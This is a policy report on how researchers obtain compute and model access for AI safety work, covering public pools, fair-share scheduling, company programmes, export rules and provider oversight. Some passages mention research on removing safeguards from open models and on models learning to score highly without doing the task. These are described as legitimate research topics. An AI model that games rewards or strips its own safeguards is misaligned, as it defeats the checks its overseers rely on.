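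The European Union and its partner countries pool their machines through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) examined its potential for AI research. In 2025, EuroHPC opened three routes for companies developing AI. The smallest offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours, just enough for the fine-tuning study, and granted them first come, first served, within days. The second offered up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the third, for larger requests, required a fuller review. A startup working on safety could use these routes, but university researchers had to apply through separate calls for science.

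### Choosing among applicants

Expert review is the usual way to allocate large amounts of computing. Reviewers can reject projects that will not work and catch people asking for too much. Michael and Middelkoop show applicants a real request for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants behind it cited earlier experiments that came to at most 5,600 GPU-hours and never explained how they got from that figure to 72,000. In a better example, a group requests $16,000 to use OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year, based on its monthly users and a test of how many tokens they need. The group still made a small arithmetic error, writing $1,335 a month when the prices and token counts give $1,375.

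Review tends to favour people who already have computing. NAIRR's reviewers look for evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale, which a group that has only ever had four chips will find difficult to provide. Such a group can apply for a start-up allocation with an online form and at most one page of explanation, and it hears back within two weeks. It can then use its test results to support a full request.

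For small requests, full review may cost nearly as much as the computing. Suppose a researcher spends two days on a proposal and two reviewers spend an hour each reading it. At $100 an hour, those 18 hours cost $1,800. A thousand GPU-hours at $2.74 each cost $2,740, so the proposal and review cost about two-thirds as much as the computing. For 100,000 GPU-hours, they would cost less than 1 percent as much. It makes sense to approve small requests quickly and review large ones carefully, as ACCESS does with its tiers.

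Allocating computing to whoever applies first is quicker and needs no judgement about quality, but it rewards people who hear about the scheme early and have staff to fill in the forms. The US Department of Energy gave applicants about six weeks to prepare for the first deadline of a $293 million programme of AI grants. Allen and Taufer think such short deadlines may likewise favour institutions with established teams and administrators. A pool can reduce this advantage by collecting applications for a month before deciding, but everyone then waits longer.

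A lottery gives everyone who passes a basic check the same chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for some of its grants for over a decade, and the British Academy adopted one for small grants in 2022. Some AI companies also use lotteries for their own schemes. The method works best when reviewers can tell which proposals are sound but not which of those will turn out best, as often happens with small exploratory studies. It would be a bad way to allocate chips to an evaluator with one week to test a new model, because the evaluator needs to know in advance that the chips will be available.

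CAIS relies more on the judgement of its staff. They approve each project and can move an urgent job up the queue, which lets a small charity respond quickly without convening a panel. But applicants have to trust the staff to be fair, and those who disagree with CAIS about which safety research is valuable have no one else to appeal to.

### How a fair-share queue works

Approved researchers still have to share the machines from day to day. Slurm, the scheduling program that CAIS and many universities use, can give priority to teams that have recently used less than their share. The usual formula is:

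priority = 2^(−usage ÷ share)

Here share is the fraction of the cluster the managers have assigned to a team, and usage is the fraction of recent computing the team has used. A team that has used nothing has a priority of 1. One that has used exactly its share has a priority of 0.5, and one that has used twice its share has 0.25.

Suppose teams A and B have equal shares of a cluster. Over the past few weeks, A has used 8,000 GPU-hours and B 2,000. A's priority is 2^(−0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.33, and B's is 2^(−0.2 ÷ 0.5), or 0.76, so if both submit a job, B's goes first.

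Old usage gradually stops counting. Many clusters halve its weight every week or two. If A now pauses for a week while B uses 5,000 GPU-hours, and the weight halves in that time, A's total falls to 4,000 and B's becomes 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000. A has then used 40 percent of the total and moves ahead of B:

| Situation | Priority of team A | Priority of team B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, A has used 80% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
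| Equal shares, one week later, A has used 40% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| A's share is 75%, A has used 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The last row shows what happens if the managers give A a larger share from the start. A's heavy use then lowers its priority much less, but B still goes first because A has slightly exceeded its share.

Enforcing these shares doesn't require leaving chips idle. If B has nothing to run, A can use the whole cluster, and the only penalty is that A waits longer when B comes back. The rule therefore suits research groups that are busy at different times. It works less well before a conference deadline, when everyone submits jobs at once. CAIS warns that reserving chips in advance may be impossible in those weeks.

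The formula doesn't account for a job's importance. An evaluator testing a dangerous model and a student repeating an old experiment have the same priority if their teams have the same usage and share. Managers can correct for this by giving the evaluator's team a larger share or a separate urgent queue. They also have to watch for large groups that register as several teams to collect several shares. The formula alone could leave a heavy user waiting indefinitely, so most clusters also raise a job's priority the longer it waits.

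### How long researchers wait

Researchers have to wait for approval and an account before they can join the queue for a machine. In 2024, Argonne told NAIRR applicants that requests submitted by the 15th would be decided by the end of the month. By September 2025, a decision could take three months, and setting up the account could take up to three more weeks. The two decision times may not be directly comparable, because the later one includes matching the project to a machine. Still, a researcher who applied for a full allocation in early January might not run anything until late April.

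Once researchers have access, their waits depend mostly on how full the machine is. Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, reported that the AI section of its Gautschi cluster was at nearly 100 percent use. The centre called this a success by many measures, but it consulted researchers and changed the scheduler in November to shorten their waits.

Waits grow sharply as a cluster nears full use. Consider a simple model of a cluster the size of CAIS's, with ten servers of eight chips each, where each job needs one server for 20 hours on average. If jobs arrive at random and run in order of arrival, the average wait is about 4 hours when the servers are busy 80 percent of the time, about 13 hours at 90 percent, and nearly four days at 98 percent. Jobs that need several servers at once would wait longer. Operators who judge a pool by how busy its chips are will therefore tend to keep researchers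 waiting, and those who want to serve evaluators with deadlines have to leave some chips free.

There is much less evidence on how many applicants a pool turns away. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, the NSF reports how many teams and students it has supported, but not how many applied or how much of their allotted computing they used. The Center for AI Safety's review of 2024 covers researchers, papers and citations, but not rejected applications or waiting times. Its closed application form suggests that demand for the cluster exceeds supply, though the center may also lack the staff to review more projects. Demand for free computing may well be growing, since the success rate of NSF grant applications fell from 26 to 19 percent in fiscal year 2025.

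Unused allocations matter as much as rejected applications, because another team could have used those hours. NAIRR tells people to apply only when they are ready to start and gives them 12 months to finish. A team that loses its programmer in the second month may still hold its allocation until the end of the year. A pool could release hours quarterly and give any that a team has not used to another team. CAIS avoids most of this problem by not reserving hours, so a team that runs no jobs takes up no chips.

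### What support costs

Researchers may also need help getting their software to run. CAIS answers questions on Slack, and NAIRR has tried more intensive support. In June 2025, the NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center extra money to support 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. Each project got its own specialist in AI or large datasets, and the center added a team to help with matters such as security, moving data and managing the allocation.

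The NAIRR operations centre will receive $7 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what brokering costs on a national scale. The pilot took on about 360 teams and educators a year, so if that rate continues, the centre will cost about $19,000 for each of them. That figure covers more than support, because the centre also has to build a website and coordinate dozens of providers, but it leaves out the supercomputing centres' own support staff.

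A charity's cost per GPU-hour depends heavily on the size of its cluster. An engineer and an administrator who together cost $400,000 a year would add 57 cents to each GPU-hour on an 80-GPU cluster that never stopped running, but only 9 cents on a 500-GPU cluster. That saving requires the same two people to be able to run the larger cluster, which depends on who uses it. Five experienced groups running the same software on 500 GPUs may need less help than 60 beginners sharing 80.

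## What do AI companies give outside researchers directly?

AI companies also give computing to researchers without a pool or broker. Nearly all of it is time on models, and the programmes differ most in how deep their access is. A free seat on a chat service is the shallowest. API credits let a researcher's own software send thousands of queries, and fine-tuning lets the researcher change a model. The deepest access is to a model's internal activity, or to a model the company has not released.

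### Free seats for scientists

The largest programme is OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which in July 2026 offered 100,000 researchers free use of the company's most advanced models through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compared the package to OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan. Only universities with a high level of research activity qualified, and each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. OpenAI planned to start with 10,000 people, but within two weeks it had more than 13,000 applications, enough to fill up to 65,000 seats. It therefore chose the first group by lottery among eligible applicants, according to an update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). If every winner filled all five seats, only 2,000 applications, or about 15 percent, could succeed in the first round.

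In November, OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 people but gave new recipients a cheaper product. It announced 50,000 new grants in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each giving ChatGPT Plus to a researcher and up to two collaborators. Plus has usually cost $20 a month, so a year is worth about $240 per person at list prices, compared with $2,400 for Pro. OpenAI also replaced the lottery with first-come, first-served selection. By then, 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined, according to the Chinese technology news outlet Zhidongxi.

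OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* currently limits applications to research faculty and postdocs, which excludes the staff of independent safety nonprofits. Applicants must also have published in the past three years in one of seven fields. These are computer science and six fields in the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering, so a university safety group can apply but a legal scholar who works on AI regulation can't.

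Anthropic's equivalent is smaller but open to nonprofits. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* offered 10,000 seats for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. The head of a lab applies and can then add up to 24 colleagues. The terms, set out in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), admit universities and nonprofit research institutes but exclude companies, so a safety startup would have to pay. The discount doesn't cover the API, and after the free year the plan renews at the normal price unless the lab cancels.

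Researchers mostly use such seats as an assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people on OpenAI's programme and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. In a survey of 251 participants, reported by Zhidongxi, respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. These were their own estimates, and the company that surveyed them had given them the product free. But even a smaller gain would be valuable to a safety researcher who needs help writing experiments for an open model. A seat is much less useful for experiments on ChatGPT itself, because the researcher can't easily send it 10,000 identical prompts or control every setting.

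### API credits

Credits solve that problem because they let a researcher's software put the same questions to a named version of a model and record every answer. OpenAI gives them through its Researcher Access Program to people studying responsible deployment, the risks of AI or its effects on society. It particularly wants applicants who are early in their careers or have little money. Applicants can receive up to $1,000 in credits, which are valid for 12 months on any publicly available model, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and can take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses a deadline might wait four months.

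The $1,000 grant buys 100 million tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million. That would pay for 250 tests the size of the one that checked GPT-3 for bias, but only a tenth of a billion-token evaluation on long programming tasks, so the grant suits short questions much better than tests of AI agents.

Anthropic has a similar programme for safety and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It offers free API credits for topics it considers a high priority, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Applicants fill in a form about their team and topic. Earlier, Anthropic asked them to email two or three sentences about their plans, with links to their previous work, as described in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*.

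Natural scientists can apply for much more. Anthropic's AI for Science programme initially gave up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). By August 2026 the limit was $50,000 per project, fifty times OpenAI's limit for safety research. The programme mainly supported biology at first, but Anthropic now wants projects from other sciences too. In July, Anthropic (2026) opened a round offering up to $50,000 over six months for work on rare genetic diseases. Another round was for up to 50 projects using Claude Science, its software for researchers. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that those awards were up to $30,000 each, with up to $2,000 of computing for some projects from the cloud firm Modal.

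Anthropic scores the applications itself and checks them for biosecurity risks. Its rules exclude residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and they permit Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising forever, without payment. Anthropic can cancel the programme at any time, so the credits are a poor basis for work that must continue for years.

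Credits also don't give access to every model. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could help someone make a weapon, so biologists and chemists have to use the company's Opus models. A separate programme, developed with the US government, has begun to give life scientists access to the more powerful Mythos models. An expert in biological weapons who wants to know what an attacker could learn from the best model would benefit more from admission to that programme than from another $50,000 in credits.

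### Fine-tuning credits

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, lets researchers change models as well as question them. Customers of its Tinker service write their own training procedure, and the company runs the machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. At October's price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, $50,000 would rent about 18,200 GPU-hours, enough for nearly four fine-tuning studies of 4,800 hours. This comparison is rough because Tinker charges by the token, but Tinker also saves researchers from running a cluster.

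The company suggested several experiments that need this kind of access. One would train a model in defensive computer skills, such as finding and repairing flaws, then measure how much the training also helped attackers. Others would test whether a model's safeguards survive training meant to remove them, or whether removing dangerous material from the training text keeps a model from learning it. Researchers could also study why training on a narrow bad habit sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, or look for early signs that a model is learning to get high scores without doing its task.

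Thinking Machines had recently released its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it would benefit from good answers. It described its list as incomplete and invited other proposals. The restriction to open-weight models matters more because researchers can't learn how well the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude would hold up from an experiment on Inkling, even if it shows that a safeguard is fragile in principle.

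### Fellowships

Fellowships give the most computing per person. Fellows at Anthropic spend four months on a safety project of their own with guidance from the company's staff, and they don't need a doctorate or earlier work in machine learning. Anthropic pays about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, or $60,000 over the four months. The stipend was $3,850 a week in the summer of 2026 (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). Over 17 weeks, the stipend comes to about $65,000, so each fellow costs Anthropic roughly $125,000, not counting the mentors' time.

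This money does not buy much deeper access. Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with open models and public APIs, which any outsider with the same budget could use. Fellows do seem to use the time well, since over 80 percent of those in previous cohorts produced papers. More than 35 percent of past fellows later joined Anthropic, so the programme is partly a way to recruit.

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers, engineers and practitioners a stipend, access to OpenAI's models and technical support. In return, OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset on a subject such as robustness, privacy or the oversight of AI agents. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* noted that the company had not explained how it would use the findings in decisions about its products. Google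 places student researchers and fellows on its own teams for several months, and some of them work on safety.

A fellowship suits someone who can leave other work for a few months. It is little help to a nonprofit with ten researchers and a two-year plan, which would have to send its staff away one at a time and bring them back when the money ran out.

### What labs offered in 2024, and what has changed

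Companies' support for outside safety researchers used to be smaller and much less formal. A forum post from 2024, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, went through the main companies one by one:

| Company | What outside safety researchers could get in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,000 in credits for some, occasionally more; free API access for some holders of a charity's grants; mentoring |
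| OpenAI | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o; GPT-4 fine-tuning for some academics; early access to GPT-4 for a few people |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of its Gemma models, with tools for studying their internal activity; some of its tests for dangerous abilities; mentoring |
| Meta | Weights of its Llama models |
| Microsoft and xAI | Nothing |

Since then, the sums have grown and application forms have replaced many private arrangements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had mentored outsiders through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Anthropic now runs its own fellowship with a computing budget. Microsoft has pledged cloud credits through the NAIRR Pilot, but these are for AI research in general, not specifically for safety.

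Deep access to closed models has changed less. In 2024, the post reported only one outsider, identified as "Ryan", with fine-tuning or deeper access at Anthropic. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to a small number of safety researchers before its release. In 2026, companies still choose recipients case by case, as OpenAI did when it let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards.

The amounts can now be very large, however. Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and in September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page reports that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. A professor or a small nonprofit can't get the same access by filling in a form. How deep evaluators' access should go depends partly on what a company can safely reveal.

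### Most of the giving is shallow

OpenAI's target and Anthropic's first round add up to 210,000 chat seats. By comparison, Anthropic has supported hundreds of projects, according to its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). Google's offer to European researchers covers 200 people, a thousandth of OpenAI's target.

The difference is less extreme in money terms. If people took up all 150,000 of OpenAI's new Plus seats, a year of them would be worth $36 million at list prices, enough to pay for 720 grants of $50,000. The seats probably cost OpenAI less than $36 million, because many people will hardly use them, though a few heavy users could each cost it more than the $240 annual list price. OpenAI has also promised more than $250 million through 2027 for outside science as a whole, and Anthropic has promised $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission,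 a US government programme to speed up science with AI. Neither sum is specifically for safety research.

The programmes leave safety researchers with quite different possibilities:

| Access | Largest published award | Safety research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chat seat | About a year's use | Reading, writing and coding for experiments on other models |
| API credits | $1,000 at OpenAI for safety work, $50,000 at Anthropic for science | Testing the answers of public models |
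| Fine-tuning credits | $50,000 from Thinking Machines | Removing safeguards from open models, or training models with known flaws |
| Fellowship | About $60,000 of computing from Anthropic | A four-month project, mainly on open models and public APIs |
| Internal activity or unreleased models | No standard award | Testing a model before release, or studying how a closed model reaches its answers |

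The clearest omission is interpretability research on the leading closed models, which needs access to a model's internal activity that chat seats don't provide. The credit programmes also do little for researchers who want to compare a model with and without its safeguards, because they generally cover the product that ordinary customers buy.

Pretraining is also left out, because of the form the support takes. Training a pair of ten-billion-weight models takes 16,600 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $45,500 at $2.74 an hour. A $50,000 award would be enough if the researcher could spend it on chips, but Claude credits pay for Claude's answers, and Tinker credits pay for adjusting models that somebody else has already trained. A fellow's budget might cover the experiment, but the experiment would use most of the money meant for four months.

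### The gap between an award and permission to use it

A researcher with an award may still need permission from an employer. In *After the Award*, the paper that examined ten access programmes, Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for what separates receiving access from having the institution's permission for the intended research. The gap may consist of waiting time, extra approvals, duties that nobody has accepted, or no clear way to get a decision. Award figures don't show this gap because a company can count a seat as given, and the university can count the same request as received, even if no research has begun.

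Lavinda started with 15 programmes and saved their public documents on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified for the study because they offered frontier models or computing for AI, named academic or nonprofit researchers as intended users, published their terms, and were still taking applications or planned another round. AI companies ran six, universities and a consortium ran three, and the tenth was the NAIRR Pilot. Lavinda wrote ten questions to ask about each programme, tested them on three, revised them once and then fixed the wording. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the same documents each produced a set of answers.

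Hidden requirements, such as a task that only a university office could perform, were rarer than expected, and both readings found only three in the whole sample. All ten programmes were easy to find, and nine stated who could apply. The documents were much vaguer about what happened after an award. In addition to the missing end dates and liability rules, seven programmes published no measure of whether recipients used their access or produced anything with it. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the terms did not establish that a recipient could start the intended work without further action by the institution.

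This last result is the least certain. It includes possible and unclear obstacles as well as definite ones, and the two readings matched for only five of the ten programmes (Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the readings always matched on whether the terms state how long access lasts. A company may also explain privately what its public terms leave out, so the study measures gaps in documents better than delays in practice.

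As evidence of delay, Lavinda describes a request for a 25-seat workspace that received only an automated ticket in 18 days. The request covered supervised students working with public or unrestricted information and asked what approval the university required. The university had still not answered when the paper appeared. This is one participant's account, but it shows that a researcher can follow a detailed AI policy and still not learn who makes the decision.

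Waiting may also use up the award. Lavinda cites the terms of Anthropic's plan for scientists, under which the free year starts when a lab signs up. Anthropic may close a plan that nobody uses for 90 days in a row. A lab that waited four months for its university to reply could therefore lose its seats for obeying the university's rules. Applicants to AI for Science must promise that they already have every consent their employer requires, so they are responsible for any mistake about those rules.

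Lavinda proposes that programmes publish five things about their awards:

- the share of recipients who ever use them for substantial work
- the time from award to first use
- whether the recipient's institution has approved the work, is still deciding or does not need to
- whether the project is still active after a fixed period, such as 90 days
- who is responsible for added users, restrictions on data and the running of the account

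A company could easily collect the first two, since it can see when an account sends its first serious request. The third depends on researchers reporting accurately, and some may not want to tell a company that they started without permission. Universities would have to publish who decides, what evidence they need, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The University of Maryland already does some of this. Its *Claude Team for Scientists* lets staff use Claude with most sensitive data but requires a review for the most restricted kind, such as export-controlled material, and gives an email address for anyone unsure which rule applies.

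### Universities and foundations that already pass on credits

Three of the programmes in Lavinda's sample are brokers in practice. The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute awards Claude credits, Stanford HAI awards Google Cloud credits, and the Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of institutions, awards credits for AI computing. Toronto's was the only one of the ten programmes in which both readings found a direct route from award to use. Only Toronto, Connecticut and ChatGPT for Academic Researchers had any measure of use or results, and the ChatGPT programme's figures described scientists' use of ChatGPT in general, not what its recipients had done. Stanford's terms were as vague as most of the companies', so a university's involvement doesn't guarantee clear rules. But a university that gives credits to its own staff can arrange its own approval before it makes the awards.

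Companies are using more intermediaries of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic named 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in AI for Science. The Australian National University had joined in the spring, the only university among four Australian research institutions to do so, according to ANU (2026). Universities can also manage some of OpenAI's free seats by choosing which staff get them and sending the invitations.

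The nearest example in safety research is the free API access that Anthropic gave some grantees of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, by 2024. Open Philanthropy had already vetted the researchers and their projects, so Anthropic had less checking to do. A broker could do the same vetting for researchers who want to fine-tune models or use models without the usual safeguards, since companies have more reason to worry about who gets these kinds of access.

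## How do providers control what their computing is used for?

A provider first controls its computing by vetting applicants. It can also require an approved purpose, write limits into the contract, cap how much a project uses and monitor the work. It can always shut a project down because it runs the machines. A broker usually knows much more about the research, though, so the two have to agree on who does which check.

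### Who is the customer?

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require firms that rent out computing on a large scale to check their customers in much the same way banks do. Before opening a business account, a bank has to establish who the customer is, who owns the business and what it does. Under the proposal, providers would verify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, but only for customers above some threshold. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud firm can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip that ends up in the wrong hands.

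Rules aimed only at frontier-scale training would hardly affect outside researchers. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. An H100 doing 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour would need about 69 million hours to reach that, so a pool of 500 H100s would take 16 years. A much broader Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 would have made US cloud firms verify every foreign customer, however small, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. A British broker passing on Amazon's computing might have counted as a reseller. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office.

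A broker can check researchers better than a provider can, because it reads their proposals, knows their field and can ring a former supervisor. A provider is better at checking organisations against sanctions lists, which large cloud firms already do for all their customers, and it can see payments and login locations. But if a broker rents the machines in its own name, the provider may never learn who the researchers are. Banks that serve other banks have the same problem, and they deal with it by examining the other bank's checks and keeping the right to ask about particular transactions. A provider could treat a broker the same way.

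Small safety groups can be awkward to verify. Some are not legal entities and work under a fiscal sponsor, a larger charity that holds their money and signs their contracts. The broker then has to check both the sponsor and the people who will use the chips.

### The US rule on remote access

Ownership checks became more important on 19 November 2026, when a US rule on remote access to chips took effect. US export law had long restricted who could buy advanced chips but not who could rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not import an H100 chip could still rent one in Malaysia.

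BIS had already started to close this gap. In January 2026, its terms for exporting some chips to China required recipients to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). In May, it confirmed that its chip controls also apply to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in restricted countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

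The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give certain customers a significant amount of computing. These are customers with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers customers anywhere whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the customers are.

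"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
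|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits capacity rather than GPU-hours. The whole CAIS cluster has about 3 percent of the threshold TPP, and 500 H200s have about two-thirds.

Data centres have to investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a centre starts giving such customers more than the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

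A centre can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to customers from the listed places.

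The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Some of this may change, since the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects comments on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, and says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal are contestable. Providers are unlikely to wait for the outcome, though. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

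### Foreign researchers and foreign machines

The main requirement probably does not apply to a broker whose machines are all in the United States, even if some of its researchers are abroad, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. BIS's summary also refers to overseas data centres. However, the detailed text covers data centres "wherever located", so a broker with users from the listed places should get legal advice. Other export controls and sanctions still apply to those users.

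A broker that uses machines abroad needs to record where each research organisation has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it, because the new test depends on these facts and not on a researcher's nationality. A Chinese student at a British university works for a British institution, but a London startup with a Chinese parent company is covered even if all its staff are British. Joint projects need more care because the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" an organisation. It could therefore apply to a British professor who trains a model on behalf of a company in Shanghai.

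Even a small award might put a provider over the threshold if it has other customers from the listed places. Suppose a data centre in Norway already rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, and a broker there lends 64 more to a university in Beijing. The safest reading of the rule adds the two together, which gives 764 chips and about 12.1 million TPP, just over the threshold. The broker's own records would not show the other rental, so it would have to tell the provider about the university before lending the chips. The provider may well refuse, since 64 chips bring in little money compared with the cost of a licence application.

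If a broker's software automatically moves jobs and data among five providers' data centres, lawyers would have to consider whether the broker has linked them under the rule. Keeping each project at one site would reduce this risk but leave some spare capacity unused.

A company in Singapore that gave its old H100s to a local university would probably need a US export licence, even though the chips would never leave the country. US export law treats a change of user within a foreign country as a transfer, which the rule also covers. A US-headquartered charity that kept the chips and let others use them remotely might qualify for the exemption if the reports were filed.

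The broker does not need to plan around the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and the new rule formally rescinds. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud firm could in some cases have been an accomplice to a customer's illegal export of a model under the January rule, and was supposed to ask about the customer's plans. The new rule also removes the special export category for model weights.

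### Approving a purpose

A provider can decide which broad kinds of work to accept, but it is badly placed to judge a safety proposal. If a nonprofit wants to make a model lie, a cloud firm's compliance officer will probably either refuse the proposal or approve it without understanding it. A broker can send the proposal to people who know why such models are useful and can judge whether the experiment needs a dangerous one. CAIS already approves projects in advance.

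The approval should set limits and leave the details to the researchers, who might change an experiment every day. For a fine-tuning study, it could name the open models the group may modify and the kinds of behaviour it may train into them. It should also state who may hold the resulting weights and whether the group may publish them. The group could then run as many variations as its quota allowed and would need new approval only to exceed one of these limits.

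Reviewers should also ask how much the research would help somebody build a more capable model. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may improve both safety and capability. The broker's reviewers will sometimes misjudge the effect on capability, but unlike a provider looking at network traffic, they have read the research plan.

### Contracts and quotas

The contract makes the terms of the approval binding. If the broker rents the machines, it promises the provider that users will follow certain rules, so it needs the same promises from each researcher. The broker is liable for any rule it fails to pass on. If the researcher signs directly with the provider, as under CloudBank, the broker has less liability but also less control.

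Providers are best placed to write the rules that protect their machines, such as bans on attacking other customers. Brokers should negotiate the rules on research, because standard terms can forbid work a researcher has permission to do. A ban on creating malicious software, for instance, might cover a study of whether a model writes insecure code. The contract needs an exception for the approved project, and whoever handles the provider's security alerts needs a copy.

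A quota limits the damage if somebody breaks the rules. The broker should set its size from the research plan, and the provider should enforce it, because researchers can easily exceed a limit they have to enforce themselves. If a thief steals a password on Friday evening and uses 64 GPUs for 60 hours at $2.74 per GPU-hour, the loss is about $10,500. A limit of eight GPUs at a time would reduce it to about $1,300.

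Quotas work less well against dangerous fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small open model can take only a few GPU-hours, and removing its safeguards may take even less, so any allocation large enough for useful research also allows this kind of misuse. A quota can prevent a researcher from secretly pretraining a large model, but for small models providers have to rely mostly on the approval and the rules on weights.

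### What a cloud firm can infer from bills and network traffic

Once the project is running, the provider can learn a lot about it without reading the customer's code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes cloud firms as possible regulatory intermediaries, which help a government apply its rules to others, as banks do with laws against money laundering. According to the paper, a cloud firm could secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report about their work and sometimes enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

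The bill is the simplest evidence. It shows the type and number of chips and how long the customer had them, which gives a firm upper limit on what the customer could have computed there. Suppose a group rents 64 H100s for two weeks:

64 × 336 hours × 3.6 × 10^18 operations ≈ 7.7 × 10^22 operations

This estimate assumes every chip ran at full speed throughout, so the real figure is lower. The group's total on those machines must be less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Bills are much weaker evidence that a customer did train a large model than that it didn't, because the same GPU-hours could have been used for answering questions or simulating the weather.

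Technical records help providers distinguish training a model from running one to answer users' questions. In a typical training run, all the chips stay busy for days, exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals and periodically save a checkpoint. A service that answers users' questions is usually busier by day than at night and exchanges more data with the outside world. A provider can measure most of this from power use, network traffic and storage.

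There are many exceptions. Running an open model over a billion tokens for interpretability research keeps the chips steadily busy with hardly any outside traffic. Fine-tuning on one server produces no traffic between servers. Training by trial and error is particularly hard to classify, because the chips may spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference, even though the purpose is to change the weights. For Reflection AI's Beam, this kind of training may have used more GPU-hours than the main training stage.

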